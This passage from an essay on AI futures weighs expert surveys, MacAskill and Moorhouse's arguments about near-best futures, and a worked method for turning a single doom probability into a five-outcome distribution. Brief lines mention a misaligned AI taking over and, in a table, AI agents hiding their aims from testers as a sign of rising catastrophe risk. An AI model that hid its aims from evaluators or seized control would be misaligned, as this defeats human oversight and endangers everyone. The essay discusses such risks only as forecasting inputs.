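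They ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently posted AI papers online. Of these respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Malicious use was the most common topic (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%), while only 3.4% named existential risk.

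That 3.4% is consistent with the earlier median of 5%, because a person can give human extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The small number also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), and some of those worries are close to what other people mean by doom.

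The criticism applies most strongly to the question that O'Donovan and colleagues quote, which asks for a single probability of extinction. The five-part question let people express uncertainty, and most did. But respondents still had to fit their expectations into five categories that somebody else had chosen. The written answers give some idea of what the middle categories might include, such as people losing their skills, a few companies controlling a technology that everyone needs, and fake videos before every election.

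When AI Impacts asked about specific dangers in 2023, it got similar answers. Grace and colleagues report that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figures were 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality. The two teams disagree about methods, but both found widespread concern about harms that most doom probabilities don't count.

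AI Impacts answers that its survey was less likely to attract an unusual group of people, citing its response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues put the London rate at 7.6%, apparently because they counted everyone who started the survey; their final dataset contains about 4% of the people they invited. AI Impacts's 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the result.

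AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are unreliable. Answers change with the wording, and the respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly wrong. It argues for asking anyway because governments already have to guess how much good and harm a technology will do when they decide whether to hurry it along or regulate it carefully, and the guesses of many well-informed people may be better than those of whoever makes the decision.

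People also may not mean the small percentages they give. In a different study, respondents gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they had to answer in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that many of its own respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny, and notes that nobody seems to have replicated the other study's result. This dispute matters much more for the doom probability than for the other outcomes. Even if the whole 9% for an extremely bad impact were a mistake, the 68% between the extremes would be no smaller unless people had misreported those answers too.

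A more serious problem for the 68% is that three of the five boxes are in the middle, so someone with no opinion who gave each box 20% would put 60% there. Correcting for this habit would raise the figure. If each answer were a mix of 30% even split and 70% real belief, as in the invented model from the previous section, the real belief behind 68% would be about 71% ((68 − 0.3 × 60)/0.7). Women were less likely to take part and generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, which may also have lowered the figure slightly.

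We can therefore be confident that most of these researchers put substantial probability between the extremes, but much less confident in how they split it among the middle outcomes. AI Impacts tried several wordings of its extinction question but showed every respondent the same five outcomes, so nobody knows how many of the "on balance good" answers would stay the same if the survey defined "good" more clearly.

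### Forecasts from 2026

More recent surveys cover parts of the distribution. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how large the impact of AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks credit cards as a technology of the decade, electricity as one of the century and agriculture as one of the millennium, with the rise of humans at the top. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of matching electricity, a 24% chance of matching agriculture and an 11% chance of matching the rise of humans, which left 30% for smaller effects.

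This is a full distribution of the size of the change, but it leaves out whether the change is good. When the Institute asked about the impact on the United States over the next twenty years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. Pew Research Center had earlier found a wider gap between experts and the public, with 56% of experts and only 17% of American adults expecting a positive impact. All of these figures are shares of people, not probabilities. An expert who chose "somewhat positive" might have been 51% or 99% sure, and might have given extinction any probability compatible with that choice.

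The Institute itself once reported a share of people as a probability. It wrote in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually say events had matched the rapid scenario. A panellist could expect 23% of the panel to say so and still be certain that the scenario would not happen. Readers pointed this out, and the Institute corrected its report.

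In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for forecasts that come closer to describing life in a future without catastrophe. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, would kill 1.65 million in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

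Yet the forecasters expected people to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advanced. None was above 6.1. Some respondents thought the new wealth would not be widely shared, or people would lose their sense of purpose. Others noted that the average had barely moved through a financial crisis and a pandemic.

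A flat line on this scale is weaker evidence of a mediocre world than it looks, because people may judge their lives against what they believe is possible. A woman who lives to 95 in good health could give the same score as her grandmother did. But the health and income forecasts don't establish a flourishing world either, because a flourishing world also has to be secure. The forecasters gave each answer separately, so the medians don't show how likely they thought people were to be long-lived, rich and safe at once.

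## Whether avoiding catastrophe is likely to lead to a near-best future

Hardly any of the people who have divided the probability of avoiding catastrophe among different outcomes put most of it on the best one. They may be too pessimistic, because there are serious arguments that a civilization that avoids catastrophe will eventually do nearly as well as it possibly could. If those arguments succeed, someone who hears "10% doom" and pictures a 90% chance of a wonderful future is roughly right.

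The simplest argument is a story in which people build an AI system far more capable than themselves. If it has the wrong aims, it takes over and leaves nothing worth having. If it has the right aims, it cures diseases, ends poverty, finds compromises that prevent wars and guards against every later danger. Because such a powerful system achieves whatever it aims for, the future is hardly ever of middling value. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, an essay on a personal website, attributes a deliberately simplified version of this story to the "rationalists" of the web forum LessWrong. It graphs the matching forecast with one peak near 0% of the future's possible value and another near 100%. Amodei's forecast, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", has the same shape.

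### Two clusters with little between them

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and his co-author define this claim precisely, call it Dichotomy, and then reject it. Dichotomy holds that human-originating life will almost certainly add either close to no value to the universe or close to some very high amount, and that nothing we do can move the future outside those two clusters. On this view, people can change the odds of each cluster, but they can't do much to improve a future within its cluster.

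The idea comes from Bostrom, who thought the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones".

Dichotomy is the view that futures fall into a very good cluster or a low one, with nothing in the middle. A pessimist can accept it and still put 95% on the low cluster. It supports treating a future without catastrophe as a near-utopia only because it rules out middling futures. That inference also requires the doom probability to cover everything in the low cluster, not just extinction.

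Dichotomy looks doubtful at first, because a dictator who ruled the world forever could make it as bad as possible, as good as possible, or anything in between. Anyone who rules out the outcomes in between needs to explain why.

### Whether good civilizations converge

Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough to a planet while others fly past. In the same way, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might inevitably go on to achieve 90%.

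Moral progress could pull society toward a near-best future. Over the last few centuries people have abolished slavery in most of the world and given women the vote, and most dictatorships now at least claim to be democracies. Better information could help too, since many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle such factual questions and point out mistakes in people's reasoning.

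Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examine these hopes in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think today's agreement is mostly about things that help with almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences will both support a malaria vaccine. But once engineers can redesign minds, the first might want to create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might see as a terrible waste. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

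Past progress may also be a poor guide because it often depended on victims who could protest. Chickens can't protest, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might design digital workers that never complain, even if people mistreat them.

Knowing what is good also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. An immortal dictator with perfect advisers might learn the truth about ethics and not care. If he expected the truth to change his motives, he might refuse to hear it to protect his current aims. Ordinary people do something similar. You may suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince you to spend the money for your partner's birthday present on strangers, but you would probably still buy the present.

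Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people might come to agree on them, but the facts could be so strange and demanding that few would act on them. If there aren't, nothing ensures that people with different starting points will reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

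The dictator example shows that a civilization could get stuck between catastrophe and a near-best future, but not how likely that is. Many definitions of doom already include permanent dictatorship, so it may not belong among the futures without catastrophe. Powerful people who aren't very interested in ethics are a bigger problem for the convergence argument, because nobody would call them a catastrophe. The walking comparison assumes that reflection doesn't lead people to the same conclusions. If good reasoning does lead there from every starting point, more reflection should bring people's views closer together. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, makes the related complaint that the essay should have defended its assumption that people would find moral truths by reflection.

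### What people would do with vast wealth

People might also converge because they become rich, even if they don't become wise. *Beyond Existential Risk* sets out this argument with the formula U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. As spending grows, f(x) levels off, while g(y) keeps rising at a roughly constant rate. For example, a tenth house adds little to the first nine.

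Suppose a woman prefers spending on herself until she has spent $10 million, and after that prefers giving. She would give nothing if she had $5 million, but 99.9% of her money if she had $10 billion. If advanced AI makes the people who run the world millions of times richer than we are, they could end up spending nearly all of their money on doing good, even if they have only a faint wish to do so.

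But the formula shows only that most of the money goes to whichever desire weakens most slowly as it is satisfied, and that desire could be selfish. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for the sake of having them. The desire could also be idealistic but mistaken, such as a desire to build endless temples to a god.

Billionaires' current giving is a little discouraging. By Forethought's figures, they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as only weak evidence, which seems right, since the argument is about fortunes far larger than any that exist now.

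### A ceiling on value

Near-best futures would be much easier to reach if value had an upper limit. One way to write this is:

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i in outcome o, and f is a function that always rises but never passes a certain level, such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Suppose everyone's wellbeing in common-sense utopia adds up to 1.5 units. Since tanh(1.5) is about 0.91, that world has about 91% of the greatest possible value. A world with ten times as much wellbeing would have almost 100%, only about nine percentage points more. On this view, humanity could have a near-best future without leaving the solar system.

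The view that a future's value has a ceiling fits most people's intuitions about utopia. It also avoids an awkward implication of views without a ceiling, which is that near-certain extinction can be better than a safer option if it comes with a tiny chance of something astronomically good.

The ceiling must, however, be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it and high enough that today's world isn't near it already. It must also apply only to the difference humanity makes. If the formula instead adds up wellbeing across the whole universe, and the universe contains huge numbers of happy aliens, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so twice as much added happiness would count about twice as much, just as it would without a ceiling.

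Suffering makes a near-best future harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill first consider a view that totals good and bad things separately and caps both totals at the same size. If one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the cap on good, one solar system of misery gets equally far toward the cap on bad. A civilization spread across 10²² stars would then lose over half its value if just one part in 10²² of it, the equivalent of one solar system, were miserable.

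Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling makes a near-best future much easier to reach. But it also implies that if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out other galaxies of happiness, adding a single common-sense utopia would turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. Someone who accepts it still has a good reason to think that near-best futures are within reach.

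People who think there is a limit to how good a future can be may also have to question whether survival is good. If happiness can add only so much value but suffering can make a future worse without limit, a future with ten times as many people in agony is about ten times as bad, while one with ten times as many happy people is hardly any better. A very small chance of suffering on an enormous scale could then outweigh a large chance of utopia.

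### When only the best uses of resources count

The middle could also be empty because the best uses of matter and energy are far better than all the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much of it as possible from each joule of energy. The claim is that the best uses are more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other likely uses with positive value. If so, a civilization that doesn't fill space with valorium achieves almost nothing compared with one that does.

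The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences may be far more intense than the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

The essay also offers a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is just under a thousandth of ten years, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience isn't much more than a thousand times better than the best you've had. The essay suggests that the first option is intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse, but adds that we may just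 lack imagination. It is agnostic about the claim as a whole.

Even if the claim is true, it counts against the view that avoiding catastrophe is likely to lead to a near-best future. It moves nearly every pleasant future from the middle of the scale into the low cluster. A hundred billion happy people would count as almost nothing unless their civilization also set out to produce valorium. Anyone who accepts the claim should expect most futures in which people survive to be close to worthless on the potential scale, unless they have another reason to think people will aim at the best use.

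### Shared control and uncertainty

Dividing space among groups would make futures of intermediate value possible again. If one group settles a third of the reachable galaxies and uses them perfectly while other groups waste the rest, the future has about a third of its possible value, even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of space could last. The same objection applies to convergence if only some groups converge on the best path.

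Uncertainty about whether Dichotomy is true also puts probability on futures of intermediate value. In an invented example, someone thinks Dichotomy has a 50% chance of being true. They think futures with between 10% and 90% of the possible value have a total probability of 2% if Dichotomy is true and 70% if it isn't. They should therefore give those futures an overall probability of 36% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 70%).

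According to the essay, this average can mislead people who are deciding what to do. If the best futures would be much better in cases where Dichotomy is true, those cases might deserve more weight. But then an even more extreme view, on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better than the rest, would deserve still more weight, and it isn't obvious where to stop. The simple average is enough for someone who only wants to know how likely middling futures are.

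### Whether aligned superintelligence would do the rest

A reader of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the Better Futures essays, argued that if humanity survives superintelligent AI, the AI can work out how to prevent every later catastrophe. This argument doesn't require people to become wise or agree about ethics. MacAskill himself quotes a list of reasons to expect that later catastrophes will be prevented: cheap detectors and sterilization could stop pandemics, settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

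These are good reasons to expect the survivors to be safe, but not to expect them to be free or happy. AI police could protect an unjust government for just as long. The reader avoided this problem by defining "surviving AI" to include fair government and the absence of a permanent dictatorship. Under that definition, humanity has to solve some of the hardest political problems to count as having survived, so most doom probabilities leave out some ways of failing. Soares's high odds of a strong utopia depend on a similarly demanding condition.

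*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* places much of the probability on futures of middling value. Its author thinks alignment may well be fairly easy, but doubts that people will use it for anything as ambitious as working out what humanity would want after long reflection. By the time an AI system could take over, weaker systems will already have changed the world and probably made people better at resisting a takeover. AI abilities will be uneven, and people will be able to trade with AI systems. The author therefore expects the future to still look like a compromise among many different parties.

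This disagreement is partly about speed. If one system overtakes everyone else within days, its aims will determine nearly everything that happens, and the all-or-nothing story is fairly convincing. If thousands of systems spread gradually through companies, armies and governments, many people who want different things will have a say in what happens.

### Value as a product of several factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a very low score on one would ruin it. The factors might include how a civilization treats digital beings, what it thinks makes a life go well, how many people it creates, how it divides up space, and how much suffering it allows. They compare this with a person who has good health, close friends and plenty of money, but whose life may still be far from the best because of severe depression.

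Suppose a civilization reaches 70% of the best possible level on each of five factors. Multiplying the factors gives a total value of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17% of the maximum. Averaging them would give 70%. To reach half of the maximum, the civilization would need about 87% on every factor, and for a near-best future it would need about 98%.

| Number of factors | Total if each is at 70% | Total if each is at 90% |
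|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a slightly different model, in which the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.031, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best future in 10,000, their standard for a best feasible future, would score about 0.64. Only about one future in 160 would reach half of that and count as mostly great.

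The result depends heavily on choices that nobody can check. Splitting one of the five factors into two, each at 70%, lowers the total from 17% to 12% without changing anything about the world. Multiplication is also wrong for good things that can replace one another, because a world with terrible music but wonderful friendships would still have a substantial share of its possible value.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model can't represent futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wild animals across the universe. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

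The weakest part of the case against the near-utopia reading is the assumption that the factors are independent. Suppose each of five factors has a 50% chance of going perfectly and otherwise fails completely. If they are independent, the chance that all five go well is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a single cause decides all of them, such as whether the people in charge are wise, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that all five go well is 50%, even though no individual factor is more likely to succeed.

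Replying to comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepted that a single decision-maker would make the factors succeed or fail together, which is an argument for concentrating power, at least outside the solar system. He said he felt torn because he shares the usual strong preference for spreading power out. Another commenter had pointed out that competition between scientists, companies and countries has brought much progress, even though it also makes AI more dangerous.

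### Trade and threats

People who never agree about ethics might still reach a near-best future by bargaining. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies to the small group. Both would get almost everything they wanted. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one side wins everything.

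Moorhouse and MacAskill think that deals between people with different values are the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would be that good. It might be enough for a small minority to care about what is truly good, perhaps as few as one in a million people, weighted by their power. Advanced AI could help by finding deals that people had missed and making contracts unbreakable. Sometimes the same resources could serve both sides. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings with plenty of both.

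Trade works much less well between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If two religions each want to fill the universe with temples to their own god, neither has much to offer the other. Either could more easily make a deal with environmentalists who want to protect a few beautiful planets. Great wealth could make this problem worse, because people who have satisfied their modest wishes may start to pursue wishes that use up galaxies. For trade to help, only some people would have to hold the right moral views, but they would also need significant power, so *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that trade will matter much.

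Threats could do more damage than failed deals. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torture millions of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Bob would have preferred a world without Alice to either outcome.

Carrying out even a few threats could ruin a future if suffering counts for more than happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for four to ten times as much. Suppose people use 5% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 95% perfectly. The future then has 95 − 20 = 75% of the maximum value if suffering has a weight of four, and 95 − 50 = 45% if it has a weight of ten. At the higher weight, the total falls to zero if threats use about 9% of resources.

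Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely and that few people write about threats in public, partly because doing so could encourage them. They aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Majorities could also ban whatever a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to most rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which someone who cares only about pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

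In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about trade and convergence raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5% to 10%. His estimate doesn't show whether futures of intermediate value are likely, because an expected value of 10% could mean a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of a worthless one, or a guarantee of a future worth a tenth of the best.

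### How much depends on MacAskill's own assumptions

Some of MacAskill's pessimism comes from the total view, which judges a future by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On that view, a perfect society that fills the Milky Way but no other galaxy has about a 20-billionth of the value available. Someone who doesn't think bigger populations are better can ignore this loss, but not most of the other losses. They may still care whether billions of digital workers are miserable, or whether today's leaders have made their own values permanent.

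Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists can all see today's world as a moral catastrophe, for different reasons. They expect similar disagreements in the future. For example, some environmentalists would want to keep most of space as a nature reserve, which would be an enormous waste on the total view. This is a good argument that no future can satisfy everyone, but it doesn't show that any particular person's ideals are hard to satisfy. A liberal who mainly wants people to be free, safe and prosperous may be fairly easy to please.

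One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's own examples supports the easy-going liberal. It divides your confidence equally among three moral views. One has no ceiling on value and gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001. The other two have a ceiling and give it 0.8. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia would count as a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging. If astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than they thought, the view without a ceiling would lose nearly all its influence over choices between futures of a fixed size, which seems absurd. But philosophers haven't agreed on a better method, and the alternatives can reverse which option looks best.

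Some critics doubt that anyone can rank distant futures at all. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* challenges MacAskill's mathematical approach with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that if human knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly finds the essays too speculative about the world after AGI, although it calls their overall argument surprisingly robust. This criticism is an equally good reason to distrust the 5% to 10% figure and anyone who is sure that survivors will do nearly as well as possible.

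### Disagreements about facts and about values

New evidence could in principle settle some of these disputes, but others would remain even if everyone knew exactly what would happen.

| Question | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|
| Will powerful people act on what they learn about ethics? | Facts |
| Will one group control most resources, or many groups? | Facts |
| Can anyone stop people from carrying out threats? | Facts |
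| Will the same cause decide whether most things go well? | Facts |
| Are ten times as many happy people much better? | Values |
| How much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering? | Values |
| Are the best possible experiences a thousand times better than ours? | Both |
| Would long reflection lead everyone to the same ideals? | Both |

Whose judgment should count is also a question of values. One reader of the Better Futures essays thought near-best futures might not be so hard to reach, because only the people living in a stable, distant future can say how good it is, and their ancestors will have steered towards what they liked. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people might redesign themselves or their children to be satisfied with very little. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts "humanity forever" views with views more open to changes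 in values. A person with a "humanity forever" view might regard a contented civilization of AI successors as a failure, however highly its members rated it.

Many of the disputes about values matter much less on a present-day scale, because common-sense utopia counts as a flourishing world on that scale whatever share of the possible value it has. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that, if humanity survives and becomes vastly richer, people will generally get much more of what they want for themselves than they do now. Someone could therefore accept their estimate of 5% to 10% and still think a flourishing world is the most likely result of avoiding catastrophe.

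The factual disputes matter on both scales. A ruler who doesn't care about ethics, or a group that carries out its threats, could both make life miserable for people alive today and waste distant galaxies.

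## Building a full distribution and checking it

A forecaster can write down a full distribution without settling any of these disputes, by giving each possible answer some probability. In the procedure below, an imaginary forecaster, Dana, starts with a single doom probability and ends with five numbers that add up to 100%. Her numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

### From one number to five

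1. Fix the event and the date. Dana starts with a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by the end of 2100, the same figure as the median answer at the Summit on Existential Security. The Summit's question left several cases open, so she decides them herself. Her 25% covers every cause, and it includes permanent dictatorship and permanent disempowerment, however comfortable. It leaves out a deliberate handover to AI successors that share human values.
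2. Fix the categories. She uses flourishing, mediocre, troubled and unclassified worlds, and writes down the rules for sorting them before she chooses any probabilities. The categories describe the world in 2100, so a world that suffers a terrible war in 2050 and then recovers could still be flourishing.
3. Split the remainder conditionally. Dana assumes that no catastrophe happens and imagines 15 equally likely worlds. She expects 4 of them to be flourishing, 7 mediocre, 3 troubled and 1 impossible to classify.
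4. Convert the shares to overall probabilities by multiplying each one by 75%. For flourishing worlds, this gives 0.75 × 4/15 = 20%.
5. Keep a class for the unknown, even if it is small. Without one, she would have to force worlds she can't judge into the other classes.
6. Test the numbers, using the checks described below.
7. Report all five numbers with the date, the definitions, the main reasons and a rough range for each.

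| Outcome in 2100 | Share if there is no catastrophe | Overall probability | Out of 20 equally likely worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | – | 25% | 5 |
| Flourishing world | 27% | 20% | 4 |
| Mediocre world | 47% | 35% | 7 |
| Troubled world | 20% | 15% | 3 |
| Unclassified | 7% | 5% | 1 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, describes "radical uncertainty", in which people can't conceive of all the relevant events. A list of specific events would therefore be incomplete. This is less of a problem for Dana's categories, which depend on how people's lives go, whatever the cause. If a technology that nobody has thought of yet causes a famine in 2095, and a fifth of humanity is still hungry in 2100, the world counts as troubled. Her 5% is only for worlds too strange for her rules to sort,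 which is why it is much smaller than the 33% that one AI researcher set aside for outcomes outside his categories.

### What would change each number

Dana should be able to name evidence that would make her raise or lower each figure. If she can't do this for one of them, she probably got that figure by subtracting the others from 100 percent.

| Outcome | Evidence for a higher probability | Evidence for a lower probability |
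|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | AI agents that hide their aims from testers; deadly viruses that small groups can make | Reliable ways to check an AI system's aims; arms treaties that countries can verify |
| Flourishing world | Longer lives in poor countries as well as rich ones; much smaller nuclear arsenals | Gains that go mostly to the rich; cheap new weapons |
| Mediocre world | Decades in which health and incomes follow their old trends | A sharp break from those trends in either direction |
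| Troubled world | Large democracies becoming authoritarian; repeated disasters with slow recovery | Dictatorships falling; quick recovery from disasters |
| Unclassified | Huge numbers of digital workers that may or may not be conscious | A convincing test for consciousness |

Forecasters' past mistakes are part of the case for giving mediocre worlds a large share. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants did no better on the questions with known answers than a simple rule that nothing would change. Many of those questions were about rare events or slow-moving trends, which favoured the rule, and the next 75 years may be less steady than the two or three the questions covered. The same forecasters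 badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July 2025.

### Mistakes that still add up to 100%

Checking that the figures add up to 100% catches few of the common mistakes, because people adjust them until they do. Suppose Dana gives permanent dictatorship a 4% chance, which her 25% already includes. If she is also thinking of permanent dictatorships when she gives troubled worlds 15%, she counts them twice. To correct this, she would cut troubled worlds to 11% and share the spare four points among all the classes in the remainder in proportion to their size, which gives about 21%, 37%, 12% and 5%. A forecaster can also leave dictatorships out altogether, by starting from a figure for extinction alone and counting a world as troubled only if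 it can recover. To find either mistake, she can imagine a specific world, such as one where a single family has used obedient AI to rule since 2060 and nobody can remove them. That world should fit exactly one row of her table.

Mixing dates is just as easy. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median answer was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Someone who subtracts the 2050 figure and then describes life in 2100 wrongly counts about five percentage points of later catastrophes as futures without one. A related mistake is to treat an event that happens before 2100 as a description of the world in 2100. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.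 Most worlds that go through such an event could be mediocre or flourishing fifty years later. Writing a date next to every number makes both mistakes easier to see.

Some figures assume that AI advances quickly, and others don't. If AI progress is slow, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 drops from 10% to 2%. Their forecast that Americans will live to 95 assumes rapid progress. Combining that life expectancy with the 2% describes a future with the benefits of fast AI and the risks of slow AI, which none of the experts predicted.

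Dana can check her figures by estimating them separately for futures with and without AGI. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If she uses 80% as her probability of AGI, the weighted average of the invented columns below matches her original distribution.

| Outcome in 2100 | If AGI arrives (80%) | If it doesn't (20%) | Overall |
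|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Flourishing world | 24% | 4% | 20% |
| Mediocre world | 25% | 75% | 35% |
| Troubled world | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Unclassified | 6% | 1% | 5% |

For catastrophe, the calculation is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If she had taken the 30% from the AGI column but kept her overall 27% share for flourishing worlds, she would have got 0.70 × 27%, or 19%, for flourishing in a world with AGI, instead of her own figure of 24%. The columns also show that, in her view, AGI makes both catastrophe and flourishing six times as likely, with most of the added probability coming from mediocre worlds.

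Forecasters can treat unclassified worlds as good ones without noticing. A person who reads Dana's table and announces a 60% chance that things turn out all right has done this by adding the 5% in the unclassified row to 20% and 35%. One way to check for this is to move the whole 5% into flourishing worlds and then into troubled ones. Flourishing worlds could be anywhere from 20% to 25%, and troubled worlds from 15% to 20%. If a conclusion holds in both cases, it doesn't depend much on the unclassified row. A forecaster who leaves 30% unclassified and is still optimistic should explain why.

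Reporting a 26.7% share would be falsely precise, because moving one of Dana's 15 imaginary worlds from mediocre to flourishing changes the overall figures by five points. Ranges are more informative. If her chance of catastrophe could be anything from 10% to 40% and the shares stayed the same, the chance of a flourishing world would be between 24% and 16%. If she instead kept catastrophe at 25% and thought the share of flourishing worlds could be anything from 10% to 50%, their overall probability would be between about 8% and 38%. Most of her uncertainty about flourishing therefore comes from how she divides the worlds without catastrophe.

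Futures without catastrophe can fall short of near-utopia without being mostly bad. People who stop expecting near-utopia sometimes overlook this, which is easy to do after reading a lot about AI risk. The 2026 forecasts about cybercrime and authoritarian rule are gloomy, but the benefit forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected weeks later included longer lives and fewer deaths from disease, even with slow AI progress. Poor countries may gain less than rich ones, since experts expected emerging and developing economies to grow by about 6% a year in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, up from 4.4% in 2025. Growth of 6% would still raise incomes greatly.

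These forecasts don't rule out a troubled world, but they do mean that someone who gives troubled worlds 60 of the 75 points should be able to say what has made life worse than today for more than a tenth of humanity in most of those worlds. If they can say only that humanity has fallen far short of its potential, they have put those worlds in the wrong row, because the rows compare life with life today.

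### Whether such probabilities are too unreliable to use

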